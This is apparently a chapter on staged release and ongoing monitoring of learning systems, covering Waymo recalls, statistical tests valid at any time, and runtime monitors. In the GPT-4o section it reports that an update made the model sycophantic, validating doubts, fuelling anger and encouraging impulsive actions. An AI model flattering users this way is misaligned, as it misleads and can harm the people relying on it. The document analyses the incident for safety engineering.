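In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Some Waymo cars stopped or slowed down and then drove on too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The software already had a feature that kept cars out of the way of buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so a waiting car sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and should move.

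Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, and monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September. Police later issued 12 citations. That makes at least 13 events in 54 days among roughly 3,000 cars, or one per 12,700 car-days. At that rate, a four-week stage with 100 cars would have an 80% chance of no events. The true rate was probably higher, since police don't see every event, but even at three times that rate, the chance of no events would be about 50%.

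Recognising and fixing the fault took much longer than the three days in the sizing example. Waymo decided on a software fix 38 days after the first known event and finished installing it 18 days later, on 17 November. It also released the fix in steps, which reduces the risk from a bad fix but leaves some cars with the known fault for longer. A temporary ban on driving near schools at the start and end of the day would have reduced the risk until the fix was installed.

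The school district in Austin, Texas, asked for such a restriction. It told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The last citation in Waymo's filing dates from 14 November, when Waymo was still rolling out the fix, so some of the five cars may not have had it. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault.

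### The freeway closures of 2026

Waymo's freeway driving is an example of the last stage, in which a system moves into a wider operating domain. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the company restricted freeway driving again. Its Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June. Waymo began to install new software on 16 June and to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

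The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers reports eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, and that Waymo then stopped using freeways in all its other markets. Later that month Waymo recalled its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. On the same day it issued a second recall because cars had failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had already fixed that fault, but at the end of November it still had no permanent fix for the freeway problem.

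Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn's closed-lane incidents. Taking the cars off the freeway worked each time because they could continue on ordinary streets. Reinstalling an earlier version of the software would probably not have helped, since the June recall covered versions going back to March 2022. The evidence for returning to the freeway was the weak point. The June fix was supposed to improve how cars recognised construction zones, but similar incidents followed within about three months.

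A better condition for return would count lane closures instead of miles. Suppose a car meets a closure once in 50 hours of freeway driving. A thousand hours then contain about 20 closures, and a version that mishandles one closure in 20 has a 36% chance of handling all of them correctly. The developer can test more closures on a track, in simulation, and by sending supervised cars to real ones. Seven failures at one construction site provide less information than seven failures at different sites, because the cars share the same software and face nearly the same situation.

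KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's ban will stay in place until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback

A fault can also get through because a stage measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI found in April 2025. Its update to GPT-4o, a model behind the chatbot ChatGPT, made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please the user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

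OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

The update did well in most of the checks before release. The results of automated tests of its abilities and behaviour generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy.

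Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

A longer A/B test would not necessarily have helped. People often like flattery, so testing more users would have made the company more confident in a measure that rewarded it. The exit condition needed a measure of harm as well as one of preference.

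The full release was also very fast, starting on Thursday 24 April and finishing the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the effect. It began restoring the old version on Monday, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to consider blocking a release over behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations, and planned an optional early test phase for some releases. These changes address the warnings it had discounted, but they still depend on someone being willing to delay a release that users like.

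### What stages can miss

Some harms are too rare for any practical stage to reveal. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road that it couldn't cross, and the company recalled 3,791 cars, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026) reports. On faster roads, the software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water. If this had happened only once in Waymo's 170 million miles, a stage of a million miles would have had less than a 1% chance of including it, and a stage in a dry month couldn't have included it. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix. Such limits are useful when the developer can describe a dangerous condition that the system can't yet handle.

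**Effects of scale.** If 500 cars stop at the same moment during a power cut, they could block a city's ambulances, whereas one car would block only a lane. A test with 20 cars would show only that each one stopped safely. Waymo partly allows for this by considering the planned size of the fleet when it sets targets for improper stops. A test with 10,000 users would also probably miss a harm that affects one user in 100,000. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the rollback, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a harm of that frequency would affect 5,000 people.

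**Units that learn separately.** These calculations assume that every unit in a stage runs the same model. If each car keeps adjusting its own parameters, 20 cars become 20 different models, and their combined hours can't be counted as test hours for any one of them. Suppose the learning rule leads one car in 100 to dangerous parameters. A stage with 20 cars has only an 18% chance of including such a car, and raising that chance to 95% takes 299 cars. The developer therefore has to count units as well as hours. It can also expand learning in stages, first restricting the parameters to a small certified region and widening that region later. Each unit needs its own saved copy of parameters that are known to be good so that it can return to them if necessary.

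**Data shaped by a bad version.** Rolling back an update restores the old parameters but doesn't remove training data that the bad version influenced. Suppose a faulty pedestrian detector runs for three days and misses people in wheelchairs. If the developer uses the detector's output to label new training images, it will label images of those people as empty road. Retraining on these images after the rollback can teach the same fault again. Similarly, later training would favour flattery if OpenAI used the ratings that users gave GPT-4o's flattering answers.

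*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how errors can persist through feedback and updates in systems that learn to predict the consequences of their actions. To prevent this, the developer should record which version produced each piece of data and keep a bad version's data out of training until someone has relabelled it. The data are still useful as test cases because they show where the version failed. If the faulty version also changed people's behaviour, for instance by leading doctors to treat fewer patients, new labels can't show what would have happened otherwise.

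### The consent of people exposed

A staged release is in part an experiment on people. OpenAI asks users to agree before they join its test phase, which is reasonable when the user bears most of the risk. A robotaxi passenger can also decline the ride, but pedestrians, construction workers and children getting off a school bus can't opt out, and they usually don't know which software version a passing car is running.

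Asking everyone an update puts at risk for consent would be impossible, and human drivers don't ask either. Keeping the old version also has risks, especially when the update fixes a dangerous fault. It is therefore better to compare the risks of the two versions, including the chance that the new one is worse than expected. But this comparison doesn't settle who should bear the risk. Waymo divides its permitted miles between cities according to what it knows about each, and Favarò and colleagues state that this isn't meant to disfavour any place. Even so, the first city to get a new capability takes a risk that benefits later cities.

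Public authorities can partly stand in for individual consent, but so far they have mostly acted after something went wrong. The Austin school district asked for its restriction after repeated incidents, and California imposed its ban after cars had entered places where people were working. A developer could involve them earlier by telling a city when a stage will begin, what would end it and whom to call to stop it. The city could then ask for conditions before the cars arrive, such as keeping an untested version away from schools.

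## Monitoring the released system and deciding when to stop it

A release stage ends after a set number of hours, but roads flood, hospitals get different patients and models keep updating for as long as a system is in use. The developer therefore has to keep monitoring after the last stage and decide beforehand how much evidence is enough to act on.

### What to measure

| Measurement | What it can reveal | Delay |
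|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as image brightness or patients' ages | Conditions outside the operating domain | Seconds |
| The model's parameters and new training data | An update that leaves its certified parameter region | None, if the check comes before the update takes effect |
| Constraint margins, such as metres to spare after braking | A system that is getting closer to a limit | Seconds |
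| Guard interventions | A learned component that relies more on its guard | Seconds for the count, days to judge which were necessary |
| Outcomes, such as crashes and missed diagnoses | Actual harm | Minutes for a crash, months for some diagnoses |

The quickest measurements are usually the weakest evidence of harm. A change in image brightness shows up at once but may not matter, while a hospital may learn of a missed tumour only when the patient comes back with symptoms. Suppose pathologists take 30 days to confirm each diagnosis. If proving a fault takes 26 days of confirmed results, the alarm can't come before day 56. Until then, the developer has to rely on inputs and margins, and can take minor precautions if they look wrong.

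### Why daily significance tests cause false alarms

An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the safety claim were true. A single test at the 1% level has a 1% chance of rejecting a true claim, but the risk grows with repetition, as it does in release tests. If the developer runs a separate test every day for a year, a system that exactly meets its claim has a 97% chance of causing at least one false alarm.

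Pooling all the data so far doesn't solve the problem. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated 200 tosses of a fair coin and tested at the 5% level whether the coin was fair, after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. At least one of the five tests gave a false alarm in 16.5% of simulations, because random results fluctuate and each test is another chance to get an extreme one. According to the textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), someone who keeps collecting data until an ordinary test looks significant will, in most typical situations, eventually get a false alarm. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) described the same problem in online experiments.

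Dividing an error budget among the days is safe but overly conservative, because each day's total contains most of the data from the day before. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, found that this approach gave looser bounds than a method designed for continuous monitoring.

### A test that is valid at any time

Such a test turns each new observation into an evidence factor, a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the claim is true, whatever has happened so far. The monitor multiplies the factors together as they arrive and raises an alarm when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate.

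With α = 0.01, the alarm sounds when the product of the factors reaches 100. If every factor is 1.2, the product is about 95 after 25 steps and 114 after 26, so the alarm sounds on the 26th step. Real factors vary, and some are below 1.

The proof is the same as for barrier certificates, with the running product in place of B. If the claim is true, the product's average can't exceed 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often anyone checks. In the coin simulation, a test of this kind at the 5% level gave false alarms 3.1% of the time, even with a check after every toss.

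This method can test the earlier claim that the system misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000. The factor is 3 for each miss and 0.9998 for each pedestrian detected, so the average factor is 1 if the miss rate is exactly at the limit. The product reaches 100 after roughly 35,000 pedestrians if the true rate is three times the limit, and after about 5,000 if it is ten times the limit. The developer doesn't have to choose the sample size in advance.

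A long good record makes this monitor slower to detect a new fault. After 100,000 pedestrians with ten misses, the product has fallen to about 1/8,000. A fault that triples the miss rate then takes about 105,000 more pedestrians to detect, because the product first has to climb back to 1. One remedy that Podkopaev and Ramdas describe is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of these tests does. This guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms, instead of limiting the chance of ever having one. At α = 0.01 with one step a day, that average is at least 100 days.

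### Testing a barrier certificate in use

Cao and colleagues use such a test to check a barrier certificate while the machine is running. Their hypothesis is that the certificate's function B still does not rise on average from any state the machine visits. The evidence factor is

1 + λ × (new B − old B)

where λ is the size of a "bet" that B will rise. The program has to choose λ before it sees the new state. With B = 0.20 and λ = 4, a rise to 0.25 gives a factor of 1.2 and a fall to 0.15 gives 0.8.

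The betting rule calculates λ by dividing the sum of recent changes in B by the sum of their squares. The weight of each change halves about every eight steps. If the sum of changes is negative, λ is 0 and the product does not change. The rule keeps λ at or below 1/B so no factor can be negative.

A simpler rule always sets λ to 1/B. The product is then the current B divided by the starting B, so at α = 5% the alarm sounds only if B rises twentyfold. A machine that starts at B = 0.1 would have to reach B = 2 to trigger the alarm, although an unsafe state may have a B of only 1. Cao and colleagues compared both rules on each system, using 1,000 starting states and 1,000 runs of up to 400 steps from each state.

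| Simulated system | Certificate | Adaptive bets | Simple bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-variable polynomial system | Valid | Alarms in at most 0.9% of runs from any start | At most 4.8% |
| Oscillator | Valid | No alarms | No alarms |
| The same oscillator, with an added disturbance after step 100 | Invalid | Alarm rate above 5% for 82% of starts | For 18% of starts |
| Oscillator with a neural controller | Invalid throughout | Alarm rate above 5% for 79% of starts | For 24% of starts |

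The false-alarm guarantee held. The detection results look better than they are, because a starting state counts as detected once more than 5% of its runs raise an alarm. With a threshold that was higher early in each run, adaptive bets raised an alarm in only about 47% of all runs on each invalid system. With the neural controller, the evidence took about 300 steps to reach the threshold, and no run raised an alarm within the first 100.

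An alarm means that the observed data no longer support the certificate, not that a crash will follow. In the disturbed oscillator, 47% of runs raised an alarm and none of them became unsafe. With the neural controller, 43% of runs became unsafe, and stopping at the alarm reduced this to 23%. A crash can also happen without an alarm, since even a valid certificate usually allows some chance of leaving the safe set.

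### The robot trial

Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In simulation, it controlled an arm that opened a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack. The researchers introduced six faults, such as rotating the movement commands by 90 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. They counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a fixed workspace. When the monitor raised an alarm, the robot stopped and locked its joints.

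Of 180 faulty runs, 83 became unsafe without the stop and 19 with it. In one run with the wine bottle, the alarm came 52 steps (2.6 seconds) before the arm would have left the workspace. In most of the missed cases, the fault pushed the arm out of the workspace within 35 to 39 steps (less than two seconds), before enough evidence had accumulated.

The result depended heavily on the threshold. The researchers set it low at the start of each run because a missed exit could have serious consequences. With a constant threshold, 40 runs became unsafe, and with a high early threshold, 65 did. The low early threshold weakens the guarantee by raising the permitted false-alarm rate from 10% to about 27% per run. There were no alarms in the 30 runs without a fault, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%.

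Stopping kept the arm in the workspace but rarely helped it finish the task. Under the weaker push, the monitor raised an alarm in half of the runs although the arm never left the workspace, and stopping reduced the number of completed tasks from 12 to 10. When the researchers used data from a few more runs to correct the movement commands, the arm completed the task in 101 of the 180 faulty runs and left the workspace in only one. This kind of correction is also an update, so on a real robot it would need its own release test.

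### Harmful and harmless changes

A monitor that raises an alarm at any change in the data will often interrupt a system that is working well. If a hospital buys a scanner that produces brighter images, the inputs change, but the model may be as accurate as before. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test for an increase in errors rather than for a change in the inputs. Their monitor raises an alarm when

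lower bound on the error rate in use > upper bound on the error rate before release + tolerance.

The lower bound is valid at any time. In the simulations, with 1,000 test cases from before release, the upper bound was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. If a model's measured error rate is 4% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the alarm is raised only when the developer can show that the error rate is above 11.5%.

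They trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on altered ones, with a tolerance of 10 points. Only shifting and distorting the digits consistently did enough harm to trigger the alarm. This alteration looked the least serious to the human eye, so human inspection would have been a poor guide to which changes mattered. On photographs with three levels of added fog, only the thickest fog consistently triggered the alarm.

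If the error rate keeps changing, the test applies to the average since monitoring began, which can hide a recent problem. Suppose a model has a 2% error rate for 300 days and then jumps to 10%. If the limit is 5%, the average doesn't pass it for another 180 days, even with perfect measurements. A developer should start a new test after each update, and regularly in between, or use a method designed to detect the moment of change. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes such a method and shows that, on average, it detects larger harms sooner.

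All of this requires the correct answers, or labels, for at least some cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow labels to arrive late, but this delays the alarm. Several later methods try to shorten that delay.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to estimate which cases the first one gets badly wrong, then monitor how many cases it flags. The second model doesn't have to estimate errors accurately. In their tests it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but usually fewer than a quarter of its flags were false alarms. The method's guarantee assumes that false alarms don't become more common after release, and nobody can check that assumption without labels.

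*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for monitoring models that keep adjusting themselves to unlabelled data. The monitor uses the model's uncertainty as a sign of error. Some of these models become more confident as they adapt, whether or not they are right, so the monitor resets its threshold on old labelled cases after each change. In one test, the researchers made a model adapt so fast that it gave every image the same label, and the monitor detected this soon afterwards. They warn that the alarm may still come too late in settings where a late alarm is much worse than a false one. The method's guarantee also depends on an assumption that nobody can check without labels.

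A few true labels remove the need for such an assumption. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses another model to label most of the cases and a small set of true labels to correct the resulting error estimate. Suppose the other model's labels imply a 6% error rate on 10,000 cases. On 200 other cases with true labels, they imply 5%, but the true rate is 8%. The corrected estimate is 6 + (8 − 5) = 9%. Poor automatic labels delay the alarm but don't break the false-alarm guarantee. The cases with true labels must be a random sample, so the correction will be wrong if doctors confirm only the diagnoses they doubt.

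### A Navy design for models that retrain themselves

The US Navy wants to use trained vision models to track activity on aircraft carrier decks, where conditions keep changing. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) proposes a design in which several networks classify each image and a manager component combines their answers, giving more weight to those rated more trustworthy. One monitor checks whether new images resemble the training data. Another checks performance requirements and reruns old test cases to detect whether the system has forgotten what it learned earlier.

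Each network has an active set of parameters that learns and a reserve set that changes less often. The active set can replace the reserve only if it meets the safety and performance standards and the reserve either fails them or performs worse. A human supervisor must also approve the change, unless someone has switched off the approval step. If the system breaks a requirement, the monitor can notify users, start retraining or shut the system down.

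The experiments used rotated images of handwritten digits instead of ships. A network trained on digits turned by up to 10 degrees classified every image correctly at 10 to 20 degrees but only 22% at 90 to 120 degrees. The first monitor's error signal grew as the images differed more from the training data. Retraining kept accuracy higher when the rotation changed slowly but made little difference when it changed quickly. In the slow case, the second monitor raised alerts for the versions that adapted too slowly or not at all.

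The results support limiting how fast conditions may change before such a system must stop relying on its own learning. They are weak evidence that the monitor works, because it used the networks' confidence in place of accuracy, which it could not measure on live data. Confidence correlated with accuracy for digits, but a network can be confidently wrong. Goodman and colleagues did not test the parts that predict and certify future behaviour, leaving that to later work.

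### Monitors that learn

A monitor can itself be a learned model. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) built one that reads the internal signals of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and predicts whether the car will crash within three seconds. Their program searches a driving simulator for situations the monitor gets wrong, retrains the monitor on them and repeats the search.

| | Highway: first version | Highway: retrained | Junction: first version | Junction: retrained |
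|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous moments flagged | 47% | 54% | 76% | 78% |
| Flagged moments that were really dangerous | 20% | 24% | 56% | 56% |

These figures are for a setting chosen to flag 5% of safe moments. The retraining helped most in difficult cases. In highway crashes that the first version had missed at a stricter setting, the share of dangerous moments flagged rose from 25% to 40%. But on the highway the retrained monitor still missed almost half of the dangerous moments, and about three in four of its warnings were false.

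A correct warning may also come too late. The first version gave an average of 2.3 to 2.5 seconds' notice in the crashes it detected. Braking at 5 m/s², a car travelling at 10 m/s can stop in two seconds, but one travelling at 30 m/s needs six. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that three seconds may not be enough to intervene.

The EvoEye monitor learns only in simulation, and its parameters stay fixed in the car. The developer can therefore test each version like any other frozen model, with separate limits on missed dangers and false warnings. Because the monitor reads the driving software's internal signals, the developer also has to retest it after every update to that software.

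Something outside the monitor has to check it in service. Reviewers can examine a random sample of trips on which it gave no warning, and engineers can regularly replay known crashes to see whether it still reacts. A second learned monitor would need checking as well, so the final check has to be something that doesn't learn, such as a count of collisions or a verified guard that acts whether or not the monitor has given a warning. A monitor that changed its own parameters on the road would be even harder to check, and Cheng and colleagues leave this to future work.

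### Missed alarms and alarm fatigue

A low false-alarm rate does not show how many real faults a monitor will catch, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would have no false alarms. The developer therefore has to measure detection separately by introducing known faults, as Cao and colleagues did, and report both the share detected and the delay before detection.

People who receive too many false alarms stop taking alarms seriously and can miss real ones. Suppose 3,000 cars each make 20 trips a day, and each trip is tested separately at α = 0.01. The guarantee allows up to 600 false alarms a day. If six trips a day have a real fault and the monitor catches five of them, more than 99% of alarms could be false.

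Cao and colleagues suggest dividing α among runs when the guarantee must cover all of them. Limiting the chance of any false alarm in a day to 1% would give each of the 60,000 trips an α of about 1 in 6 million. With factors of 1.2, the alarm would then come on the 86th step instead of the 26th. This delay may be acceptable for a slow decline in the brakes but not for a car drifting out of its lane. Pooling the evidence from all cars in one test is better for faults they share. A runtime guard must handle sudden dangers without waiting for statistical proof.

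### The response ladder

Shutting the system down is only one possible response to an alarm. The developer can plan several responses, from mild to drastic, and decide in advance which one each alarm triggers.

| Response | When it fits | Who can order it | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop learning and keep the current parameters | New training data look corrupted, or parameters approach a limit | The device's own software | An aircraft that is adapting to damage may need to keep adapting |
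| Narrow the operating domain | Failures occur in one condition, such as fog | Software or the developer's duty staff | A car may already be in the fog |
| Hand over to a fallback or a person | A safety margin is shrinking now | The runtime guard | The person may not be ready, or the fallback may not suit the situation |
| Roll back to an earlier version | The fault began with an update | The developer | The old version may have faults that the update fixed |
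| Withdraw the system | The cause is unknown, or the milder responses have failed | The developer or a regulator | People lose a service they depend on |

A single running product can trigger several of these responses. The developer might stop the system's learning when the product reaches 10, narrow its domain at 100 and roll it back at 1,000. If every factor is 1.2, the product passes these thresholds on the 13th, 26th and 38th steps. The chance of a false trigger is at most 10%, 1% and 0.1%, respectively. The mildest response, which does little harm if mistaken, comes early, and the developer has stronger evidence before taking a more disruptive one. If the evidence points to serious harm, people should be able to skip the milder responses.

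How quickly a decision is needed largely determines who can make it. A handover in traffic has to be automatic. Narrowing the domain for a whole fleet can wait a few minutes for a person, as long as someone on duty can order it without the sales department's approval. Withdrawal may need a safety board or a regulator, but a company can take its cars off one kind of road while it investigates, as Waymo did with freeways. It makes sense to let software stop the system but require a person to restart it, because a fault in the monitor could otherwise cancel a justified stop.

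### When stopping is dangerous

Like any fallback, a stop has to leave the machine in a safe state. A car that stops on a level crossing is in more danger than one that keeps moving. Locking the joints worked for the simulated arm because nobody was near it. If a real arm had pinned someone against a table, locking the joints would have held the person there. The developer has to test the stop in situations where alarms are likely, including those where the fault has already damaged the sensors or brakes.

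Withdrawing a medical device can also do harm. Suppose an update has cut an intensive-care monitor's sensitivity from 90% to 70%. If nurses working without it would notice only 50% of episodes in time, switching it off would leave patients worse off than keeping the faulty version. The hospital can keep the monitor on, tell staff not to assume a patient is well because no alarm has sounded, and add bedside checks until the manufacturer restores the old version. If the faulty monitor also recommends drug doses, the hospital can switch off that function straight away.
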